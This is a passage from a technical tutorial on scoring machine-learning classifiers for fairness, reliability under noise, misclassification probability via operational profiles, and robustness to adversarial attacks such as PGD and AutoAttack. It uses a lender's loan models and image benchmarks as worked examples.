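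Unequal group sizes can mislead even when the numbers aren't small in every cell. In Atif and Giudici's simulations, an imbalance between the groups could make the fair mechanism look less fair than the unfair one. They recommend a permutation test, in which the tester shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether the real difference between the groups' errors is larger than nearly all the differences that shuffling produces. On the mortgage data, all four of their models failed this test.

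Often the tester has no group labels, which is why Pejo's experiments with film reviews have no fairness score. A lender that never asks applicants about their ethnicity lacks these labels too, but its model can still treat ethnic groups unfairly. Atif and Giudici point out that income, neighbourhood and the type of loan can stand in for ethnicity. They leave the protected attribute out of the model but keep it for the audit, and a lender needs a similar arrangement to compute any of the scores in this section.

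An invented group is a poor substitute for a real one. For a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, Pejo followed earlier researchers and turned 5% of the pictures in each class grey, then treated the grey pictures as the protected group. The fairness score was extremely high throughout training, which Pejo attributes to the uniform way the group was made. Because the same share of every class turned grey, both groups have identical base rates, which removes the gap that causes most of the difficulty with real people. A perfect classifier would therefore score 1 on parity, instead of the 0.886 it gets with the lender's applicants. A high score on grey pictures gives some evidence of how the model handles colour, but very little of how it would treat two groups of people.

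## Scoring reliability: how often ordinary variation causes an error

Accuracy and the fairness scores in the last section come from inputs exactly as somebody recorded them. In use, inputs vary. An applicant mistypes an income, or rain blurs a road sign in front of a car's camera. In practice, a tester computes the reliability score in three steps:

1. Choose a source of variation that occurs in use, and state how large it is.
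2. Draw many varied copies of each test case.
3. Run the classifier on every copy, and count the predictions that differ from the prediction for the original.

The lender makes 20 noisy copies of each of its 1,000 applicants' records. Model A's decision on 600 of the 20,000 copies differs from its decision on the original record, so its reliability is 1 − 600/20,000 = 0.97.

The 20 copies of one applicant are not independent evidence. The 600 changes could come from 30 applicants whose decision changes on every copy, or from 600 applicants whose decision changes once. Reliability is 0.97 either way, but the share of applicants whose decision never changes is 97% in the first case and 40% in the second, so that share is worth reporting too. The margin of error on the 0.97 depends mostly on the number of applicants, so making 200 copies of each person instead of 20 would narrow it very little.

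### Steady predictions and correct predictions

Of the 600 changes, 540 turn a right decision into a wrong one and 60 turn a wrong decision into a right one. Model A gets 60 applicants wrong without noise, which makes 1,200 of the 20,000 copies. With noise, the number of wrong decisions is 1,200 + 540 − 60 = 1,680, so the misclassification probability under this noise is 0.084. As shares of all copies:

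$$\underbrace{0.084}_{\text{error with noise}} = \underbrace{0.060}_{\text{error without}} + \underbrace{0.027}_{\text{right to wrong}} - \underbrace{0.003}_{\text{wrong to right}}$$

The misclassification probability of 0.084 can't be calculated from the accuracy and reliability alone. It would have been 0.03 if all 600 changes had corrected errors, and 0.09 if all had caused them. Reliability measures how many decisions depend on accidents of data entry, while the misclassification probability measures how many are wrong for any reason. For example, a model that refuses every applicant is perfectly reliable but wrong about all 580 who repay.

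The two quantities do tend to go together. Noise changes 5% of model A's wrong decisions (60 of 1,200) but only 2.9% of its right ones (540 of 18,800). *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) reports the same tendency in real classifiers, although its experiments changed the model instead of the input. Predictions that stayed the same under larger changes to the model were right more often. A lender could therefore send its least steady decisions to a loan officer.

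### The operational profile

The figure of 0.084 applies to future applicants only if they resemble the 1,000 in the test. In software engineering, a program's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it will receive in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the same software can be much more dependable for one set of users than for another.

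Even a crude profile can change the estimated misclassification probability. Without noise, model A misclassifies 4.3% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. With 70% of applicants from group 1, as in the test set, the misclassification probability is 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.060. If the lender opens branches where half the applicants come from group 2, it rises to 0.071 for the same model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. Those mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured what real users ask.

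A log of past use is the obvious source for the profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts logged cases into types that differ in difficulty, then gives each type a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, because a short log supports only a rough estimate. In the standard version of this calculation, a type with $m$ of the $M$ logged cases gets a range from $m/(M+s)$ to $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where the small number $s$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a new branch has had 20 applicants, 8 of them from group 2. With $s = 2$, group 2's share is between 0.36 and 0.45, and model A's misclassification probability at that branch is between 0.064 and 0.069. This range covers uncertainty about the mix of groups, but not the additional uncertainty about the error rates within each group.

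Logs that also record errors are better still, but they too have gaps. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their constructed example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. Many real logs would record only that four failures happened. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The log also can't show whether an intervention was needed, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car had to brake. Similarly, lenders can't tell from their records whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

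### Estimating the misclassification probability cell by cell

A method that combines random variation with an operational profile comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They start from the definition of the misclassification probability $\lambda$, which is

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

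Here $Op(x)$ is the operational profile, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines failure probability the same way, as the long-run frequency of wrong answers to inputs drawn from the profile. We can't compute the integral directly without knowing the true label of every possible input, which nobody does, so the method replaces it with a sum over small regions, which Zhao and colleagues call cells.

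The main example is a set of points in a square with sides of length 1. Each point has one of two labels and could represent a red or green traffic light. The estimate takes four steps.

First, they find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, 0.004013. They then cut the square into 62,500 cells (250 by 250) with sides of 0.004. Since a cell is narrower than the smallest gap between the classes, all the points in it should have the same true label.

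They then estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell using kernel density estimation, which spreads each data point into a smooth hill and adds up the hills. The total height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's probability $Op_i$.

Then they estimate the error rate $\lambda_i$ within each cell by drawing random points there and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. This requires a true label for the cell. If the cell's data points all have the same label, the cell takes that label. If the cell is empty, it takes the label the classifier gives to most of the random points. They set the error rate to 1, to be cautious, if the cell contains data points with different labels.

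Finally they weight each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

Both factors are estimates with a variance, and Zhao and colleagues use these variances to compute a variance for the total. The estimated total plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance gives an upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

They applied the method to this example, two more artificial datasets, and two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles).

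| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average cell error, all cells equal | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse artificial data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense artificial data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

In the main example, weighting by the profile raises the figure from 0.0030 to 0.0049, because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. For the image models, randomly varying the pictures causes many errors that the test set doesn't reveal.

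However, the estimates for the artificial data are hard to believe. If the data represent the operational profile, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the error on the test set is a direct estimate of $\lambda$. That error is almost four times the cell-based estimate in the main example and almost ten times the cell-based estimate for the sparse data. The most likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which gives each empty cell the label the classifier predicts most often there. If the classifier mislabels the entire cell, the method records no error, and with two classes the recorded error rate of an empty cell can never exceed one half. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the table, where the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data.

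The stated confidence does not protect against this, because the upper bound allows for chance in the sampling but not for wrong labels or a wrong profile. In the main example, the bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate and far below the test error of 0.0180. That bound matches the formula only if the results column headed "variance" actually contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the bound should be about 0.0088, still less than half the test error.

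### Do the assumptions hold for real data?

Zhao and colleagues assume that the data represent actual use, but say that this assumption may well fail. Developers often collect roughly equal numbers of each class so that the classifier learns all of them, even though some classes are rare in use. The remedy is to estimate the profile from a separate set of inputs that do come from use. These inputs need no labels, so collecting them is much less work than building a new test set. If use changes over time, somebody also has to update the profile.

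The assumption that a small enough cell has a single true label is reasonable for pictures, since slightly changing a few pixels doesn't turn a dog into a cat. It fails for loans because two applicants can have identical records and one may repay while the other defaults, so no cell is small enough. The lender could still measure the error rate in groups of similar applicants, but only by counting real outcomes, not by assigning one applicant's label to thousands of invented neighbours.

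The number of cells is another difficulty. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and even splitting each number's range in half would produce more than $10^{900}$ cells. For images, Zhao and colleagues first used a neural network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, then divided this smaller space into cells and examined only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At nearly seven seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run comes to about 43 hours. The results also depend on how well the compression preserves what matters in the picture.

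Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, made the method more practical by testing a random sample of small regions around real pictures and averaging their error rates, weighted by the profile. On MNIST a few regions carried much of the weight, so the estimate varied widely and its upper bound was loose. They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. In both cases they compared an ordinary model with one given adversarial training, meaning training on inputs altered by an attack. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's model more reliable. The wheeled robot's model became more consistent on small variations of each picture but recognised fewer signs. Its average precision in detecting signs fell from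 0.98 to about 0.81, and its misclassification probability rose.

The method also assumes, mainly for convenience, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify, but doubt that an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions exists. They may be right, but the need for these assumptions is a reason to treat the bound as a rough guide rather than a guarantee.

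### How many error-free tests a claim needs

The simplest alternative is to draw labelled cases at random from use and count the errors. This needs none of the assumptions about cells, but it does need a lot of cases. If the misclassification probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence:

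$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

So $n$ tests without an error support an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate. A thousand error-free tests justify a claim of at most 3 errors in 1,000. A claim of at most one error in 10,000 needs about 30,000 error-free tests, or 29,956 by the exact formula.

A single error during testing greatly increases the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which is about testing systems that learn by trial and error, includes a table for a more modest claim, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. Supporting that claim takes 45 tests if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail. For an error rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 47,000 tests if one fails.

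Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, used the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills and is meant to let no one under 18 through. They treated the formula as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that every case is equally likely to fail, and a 17-year-old is much easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old. The formula still holds if the tester draws cases at random from the operational profile, since each draw then has the same overall chance of failing. Their test set, however, had equal numbers of each age from 12 to 17. If most of the minors who try to buy alcohol are 17, an error-free run on that set supports a weaker claim than the formula gives.

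Making noisy copies does not reduce the number of labelled cases required. If the lender made 30 copies of each of 1,000 applicants and model A got all 30,000 right, the evidence about new applicants would still come from 1,000 people, and the safe bound on the error rate would still be 3 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues' method gets more evidence from each labelled case, but it assumes that the case's neighbours share its label.

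### PRBench and the effect of training

Researchers who study random variation in images often score models on probabilistic robustness, which the first section contrasted with worst-case robustness. For one input $x$ with true label $y$, it is the chance that the model still gives the right label after a random change $\delta$ no larger than some radius $\gamma$:

$$PR(x, \gamma) = \Pr[M(x+\delta) = y]$$

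*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to compare ways of training a classifier. It covers 229 trained models across seven image datasets and ten network designs. The training methods include standard training, training on randomly perturbed pictures, six forms of adversarial training, and a hybrid that uses attacks to find regions full of errors. The paper reports each model's accuracy, training time, performance under attack and probabilistic robustness. It also reports the share of pictures whose individual score exceeds a threshold such as 99%, which shows whether the failures are concentrated in a few pictures.

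They average probabilistic robustness only over pictures that the model classifies correctly without noise, which makes it the same as reliability restricted to correct predictions. For model A, it would be 1 − 540/18,800 = 0.971.

The table gives results for one network on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The radius is the most that any pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the share of all pictures that the model gets right both with and without the noise, calculated as accuracy times probabilistic robustness.

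| Training method | Accuracy | Robustness, radius 0.03 | Robustness, radius 0.12 | Share of all pictures, 0.03 | Share of all pictures, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 99.4 | 85.3 | 92.8 | 79.6 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6 | 99.6 | 94.7 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
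| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and they cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. On their own measure, this is largely right. Both adversarially trained models in the table are steadier than the models trained on random noise, and the PGD model kept its lead when the test noise was Gaussian or Laplace instead of uniform. The hybrid is slightly steadier still at both radii, but its training also uses attacks.

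The ranking is different in the last two columns. With small noise, the adversarially trained models get fewer pictures right than the standard model does, because they were less accurate to begin with. Training on uniform noise does best, and it takes 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with about 30 for the adversarial methods and 160 for the hybrid. With large noise, one adversarial method and the hybrid lead, but training on Gaussian noise is only about three points behind. Adversarial training may still suit somebody who also needs protection from attackers, but it loses ten points of accuracy, which is too much if the only concern is slight camera noise.

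Zhang and colleagues leave out the misclassified pictures because, they argue, a model that is steadily wrong isn't robust in any useful sense. They also corrected the code of an earlier project that had counted such pictures. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring steadiness, but the classifier will misclassify some pictures in use, so accuracy should be reported alongside the score. Steadiness on training pictures is also a poor guide to steadiness on new ones. For the PGD model at radius 0.03, probabilistic robustness was 11 points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures, compared with 5 points for the model trained on uniform noise.

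### When nobody knows the distribution of the noise

All these figures assume a particular noise distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that testers rarely know the real distribution and usually pick a uniform or Gaussian one for convenience. They instead search a broad family of distributions, all with the same limit on how much the input can change, for the one that gives the model its lowest score. A small neural network controls the distribution, and they train this network to make the classifier fail as often as possible.

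One model kept 97% of its correct CIFAR-10 predictions under uniform noise and 95% under Gaussian noise, but only 76% under the least favourable distribution the search found. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the score for the same kind of network fell from 95% to 53%. With the maximum change cut to a quarter, the CIFAR-10 score fell only from 99.7% to 96.8%.

Wang and colleagues present their score as a cautious estimate for someone who knows the limits of the noise but not its shape. The score could be wrong in either direction. It may be too pessimistic because, in the main results, the noise could depend on both the picture and its true label. Darker pictures do tend to have more camera noise, but camera noise doesn't depend on the label. Allowing this dependence makes the search begin to resemble an attack, and Wang and colleagues prove that the two scores are equal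 when the family is unrestricted.

The score may also be too optimistic, because the search doesn't always find the worst distribution. In one comparison, noise that could depend on both the picture and the label lowered the score to 76%, while noise that could depend only on the label lowered it to 65%. The first kind of noise includes every case of the second, so its true minimum score is also 65% or lower, not 76%.

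### Image corruptions and natural shifts

Random changes to individual pixels are a small part of what goes wrong with photographs, so corruption tests apply recognisable kinds of damage, such as blur, fog, snow or heavy compression, each at several levels of severity. One standard measure, according to Pejo, is mean corruption error. For each kind of damage, the tester adds up the model's error rates over all the severities and divides by the same sum for a fixed reference model. The score is the average of these ratios over all the kinds of damage. Suppose a model's error rates at five levels of fog are 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%, which add up to 120%. If the reference model's add up to 150%, the ratio for fog is 0.8.

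Dividing by the reference stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average. It doesn't resolve Pejo's objection that a more accurate model tends to score better on damaged pictures anyway. To address this, the tester can also compare each damaged picture's label with the label for the undamaged original, as in the reliability formula.

A natural shift is a change in the data that nobody introduced on purpose, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a recession changes who applies for loans. The new cases have no originals to compare with, so the tester can only compare accuracy on the old and new data. Effective robustness, the other measure that Pejo mentions, adjusts that comparison for the model's accuracy on the old data. If models with 90% accuracy on the old data typically get 80% on the new data, a model that goes from 90% to 84% has an effective robustness of 4 percentage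 points.

Part of any drop in accuracy may come from a change in the mix of cases. When half of model A's applicants come from group 2, its overall accuracy falls from 0.940 to 0.929 even though its accuracy within each group stays the same. If the lender measured an accuracy of 0.90 at its new branches, the mix would account for about 1 of the 4 percentage points lost. The other 3 would come from lower accuracy on similar applicants, which reweighting the old test set could not have predicted.

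### Noise that never occurs in use

The most common way to get a misleading reliability score is to test with noise that is easy to generate rather than noise that occurs in practice. Pejo added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to pictures, numerical summaries of film reviews, and the Adult census data. Adult's 14 original columns became 108 model inputs, so most of the inputs are probably yes/no columns, such as one for each occupation.

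Gaussian noise makes little sense for categories encoded as columns of 0s and 1s. It turns a 0 into something like 0.07 and a 1 into something like 0.94, values that no real record contains. A real mistake, such as recording a clerk as a driver, changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a value even halfway toward the other value only about once in 3.5 million draws. The resulting score could be too high, because the test never includes a wrong occupation, or too low, because small, impossible changes to a hundred columns add up.

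The lender would do better to check a sample of old applications against payslips to see what kinds of mistake people make, then introduce the same kinds into the noisy copies. People might leave a zero off their income, swap two of its digits, or pick the entry next to their occupation in the list.

The check would also show how common data entry errors are. Model A's misclassification probability of 0.084 applies only if every application contains noise. If only 4% do, and they are otherwise typical, the probability in use is 0.96 × 0.060 + 0.04 × 0.084 = 0.061. Data entry errors would then cause about one extra wrong decision per 1,000 applicants, and the lender would gain far more from better predictions on clean records than from a model less sensitive to noise.

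Even with the right kind of noise, a score at one noise level can be misleading. The standard model in PRBench keeps 98% of its correct predictions at a radius of 0.03 but only 47% at 0.12, and the best training method changes between those two levels. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), however, tested models on a table of telephone customers at noise levels from 0.01 to 0.10 and found the same ranking at every level, although it scored the steadiness of the models' explanations rather than of their predictions. A tester can't know in advance whether the ranking will change, so it is safer to test at several levels and mark the one that measurements from actual use support.

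## Scoring resilience to deliberate attack

The data entry errors in the last section happen at random, but an attacker picks the change that does the most damage. An attack can find rare faults that random tests would almost certainly miss. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this makes attacks useful even to a tester who expects no attacker and only wants to know how bad the worst case is.

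### What the tester assumes about the attacker

A resilience score means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Some attackers want the classifier to give any wrong label, while others want a particular one. Carlini and colleagues point out that the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Similarly, a loan applicant who is going to default would falsify the application only to get it approved.

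A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume full knowledge, because a system's design rarely stays secret and a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to work out, such as random numbers generated anew for each prediction.

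The attack budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between an original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$. For pictures, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, and sometimes the straight-line distance. The usual budget for the small pictures in CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. This lets the attacker move each pixel value by up to eight of its 256 possible levels, which is hard to see.

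In the lender's test, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and may change each numerical field by up to 5% of its range. Each correct decision that the attack overturns counts as a success for the attacker.

### Projected gradient descent as a measuring tool

The standard attack for such tests is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It uses the model's loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input. Each step is

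$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\bigr)$$

The attack moves every input by the step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any input that has moved further than the budget allows.

A toy model approves a loan when 3 × income − 2 × debt is above 1.22, with both fields scaled from 0 to 1. An applicant who will default has an income of 0.50 and a debt of 0.20. The model computes 1.10 and correctly refuses the loan. The attack has a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02.

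1. A higher income and a lower debt both push the model toward the wrong answer. The first step therefore gives an income of 0.52 and a debt of 0.18. The model computes 1.20 and still refuses.
2. The second step gives 0.54 and 0.16, which are 0.04 away from the original values. The projection pulls them back to 0.53 and 0.17. The model computes 1.25 and wrongly approves, so the attack has succeeded.

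Unlike in this toy model, the best direction in a neural network changes from point to point, so the attack recomputes the gradient at every step and can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were very similar, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This has roughly held for models trained the way theirs was, but not for many others.

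### Resilience and robust accuracy

The attack overturns 611 of model A's 940 correct decisions. Model B, which is less accurate to begin with, loses 344 of its 860.

| | Accuracy | Correct decisions overturned | Correct decisions left | Resilience | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.940 | 611 | 329 | 0.35 | 0.329 |
| Model B | 0.860 | 344 | 516 | 0.60 | 0.516 |

Resilience divides the surviving decisions by the decisions that were correct before the attack, and robust accuracy divides them by all 1,000 cases. Therefore

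$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{resilience}$$

Resilience is better for judging whether a change to the model made its correct answers harder to overturn, because a gain in accuracy alone doesn't raise it. Robust accuracy is better for judging how many cases the model would still get right if everybody attacked. The two can rank models differently. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a resilience of 0.70 would be more resilient than model B, but its robust accuracy would be only 0.49.

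A useless model can score well on robust accuracy, just as it can on resilience. A model that approved everybody would score 0.58, higher than both A and B, because 580 of the applicants repay.

Robust accuracy is also calculated as if every applicant attacks. If a share $q$ of otherwise typical applicants attacked, model A would be right in 0.940 − 0.611$q$ of cases and model B in 0.860 − 0.344$q$. These are equal when $q$ is 0.30, so on the number of correct decisions alone, the lender should prefer model A unless it expects more than about 30% of its applicants to attack.

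The total of 611 also doesn't show how many of the overturned decisions were approvals and how many were refusals. Model A correctly approved 548 people and correctly refused 392, so between 63 and 392 of the overturned decisions were refusals. The attack's success rate among the 392 refusals could therefore be anything from 16% to 100%. A lender worried about defaulters who falsify their forms needs that rate and should report it separately.

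### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack produces an altered input that anybody can check, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists, because the attack may not have been good enough to find it. A better attack can only find more errors, so the measured resilience is an upper bound on the true figure. Model A's resilience is at most 0.35, apart from sampling error.

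Certification gives a lower bound on resilience. The tester proves that no allowed input changes the decision, rather than searching for one that does. In the toy model, with a budget of 0.02, the two fields together can move the result by at most (3 + 2) × 0.02 = 0.10, so it stays between 1.00 and 1.20. That is below 1.22, so the refusal is certain to stand. With a budget of 0.03, the range is 0.95 to 1.25, which extends above 1.22, so the proof fails.

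For neural networks, one family of methods carries such ranges through the network layer by layer, replacing each complicated step with a simpler one that is sure to contain it. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, call this approach convex relaxation. Each replacement makes the range somewhat wider than necessary, so in a large network the final range often includes several labels even when no successful attack exists.

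The other main approach, randomised smoothing, changes the classifier. It labels thousands of noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets at least a share $p$ of the vote, no change with a straight-line distance below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The price is thousands of runs for each certified prediction, and the guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, not for the original. It may also be too small for the budget in question. Moving all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 covers a straight-line distance of 1.74, more than five times that radius.

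Where both bounds exist, they can be very close. The leaderboard RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its robustness is uncertain on only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures. But its designers trained it to be easy to certify, and it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, another certified model has a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%.

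Certificates also depend on correct software. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. If the verifier works and the lender could certify 188 of the 329 decisions that survived for model A, the model's resilience would lie between 0.20 and 0.35. The other 141 decisions would stay undecided.

### Hidden gradients and too few steps

PGD uses a model's gradient to find inputs that fool the model, but some defences obscure the gradient, often unintentionally. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) divides these defences into those that include a step with no gradient and those that add randomness that makes the gradient misleading. Inputs that fool the model still exist, but PGD can't find them.

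Very confident models cause the same problem. PGD usually works with the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the true label. Suppose a network computes raw scores of 400, 100 and 50 for three labels, and the first label is right. The probabilities of the other two are too small for the usual number format to hold, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move the input. Dividing all the scores by 100 does not change the network's decisions, but it makes the gradient nonzero again.

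Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 model with 93.52% accuracy in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Its accuracy fell to 89.48% under an attack that used cross-entropy loss and to 0% under a nearly identical attack that used a different loss. A tester who ran only the first attack would have reported a resilience of 0.96 instead of 0.

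A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a useful warning sign, because the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. For one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, Croce and Hein's best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.3%, while an attack that used no gradients reduced it to 20.4%. Combining several attacks reduced it to 18.5%. RobustBench now lists 7.4%, after someone ran the gradient-free attack with 30 restarts.

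Hidden gradients are still a problem, and Talluri describes two examples from 2025. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain training settings. Kassis and colleagues tested diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before it reaches the classifier. Its apparent resilience collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and allowed for the method's randomness.

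Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, also inflate the score. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so a large number of steps doesn't prove that an attack was strong. Pejo's budget for pictures and census records was 0.3, but 40 steps of 0.007 add up to only 0.28, so an attack that starts from the original input can't use the whole budget. For film reviews the budget was 0.0015. If the step size was again 0.007, each step was several times larger than the budget, and the projection put nearly every number back at the edge of its range. Five such steps try at most five combinations of extreme values. Pejo's resilience scores are therefore probably somewhat too high, at least for the reviews.

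### AutoAttack

To take these choices out of the tester's hands, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack:

- A version of PGD with cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
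- The same method with a loss that doesn't change when all the raw scores are multiplied by a constant. This version aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench* on 50 pictures, of which the model classifies 46 correctly. The first attack overturns 19 of those, the second overturns one more, and the last two overturn none. Robust accuracy is therefore 26/50, or 52%, and resilience is 26/46, or 0.57. Ordinary PGD had left accuracy at 58%. On the full test set, the same model scores 59.53% against all four attacks, so the 50-picture result is only a rough estimate.

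Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. They also ran nine tests on models with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and seven of the scores were more than 10 points below the published figures.

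AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. Some researchers shorten it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped the FAB attack, used 40 steps instead of 100 and tested a quarter of the images, and its scores were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is tolerable for a rough comparison but larger than some gaps between neighbouring models.

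Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a way to test attacks by comparing the size of the input changes each one needs with the smallest successful changes any of them found.

The lender can't run the standard package as is. The second attack's loss divides by the gap between the highest raw score and the average of the third- and fourth-highest, and a model that only approves or refuses has no third or fourth score. The lender would need a different loss that works with two labels, and rules about which fields can change.

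### RobustBench in 2026 and attacks adapted to the defence

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their best known robust accuracy. In spring 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget had 93.68% accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, which is a resilience of 0.79. An ordinary model on the same list falls from 94.78% accuracy to 0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of 10, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The newest of them date from 2024, so 73.71% may not be the best result anyone has achieved.

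Ranking the models by resilience would change their order. The model in sixth place has 95.19% accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The certified model in 92nd place has 44.73% accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy. Both have a resilience of 0.73.

Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to its defence lowers that accuracy to 73.10%. The defence, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an already trained network. Carlini and colleagues consider such adapted attacks the most important part of any evaluation, since existing attacks are only known to work against existing defences. RobustBench's entries support this view. In all four cases below, somebody added a defence to a model already on the list.

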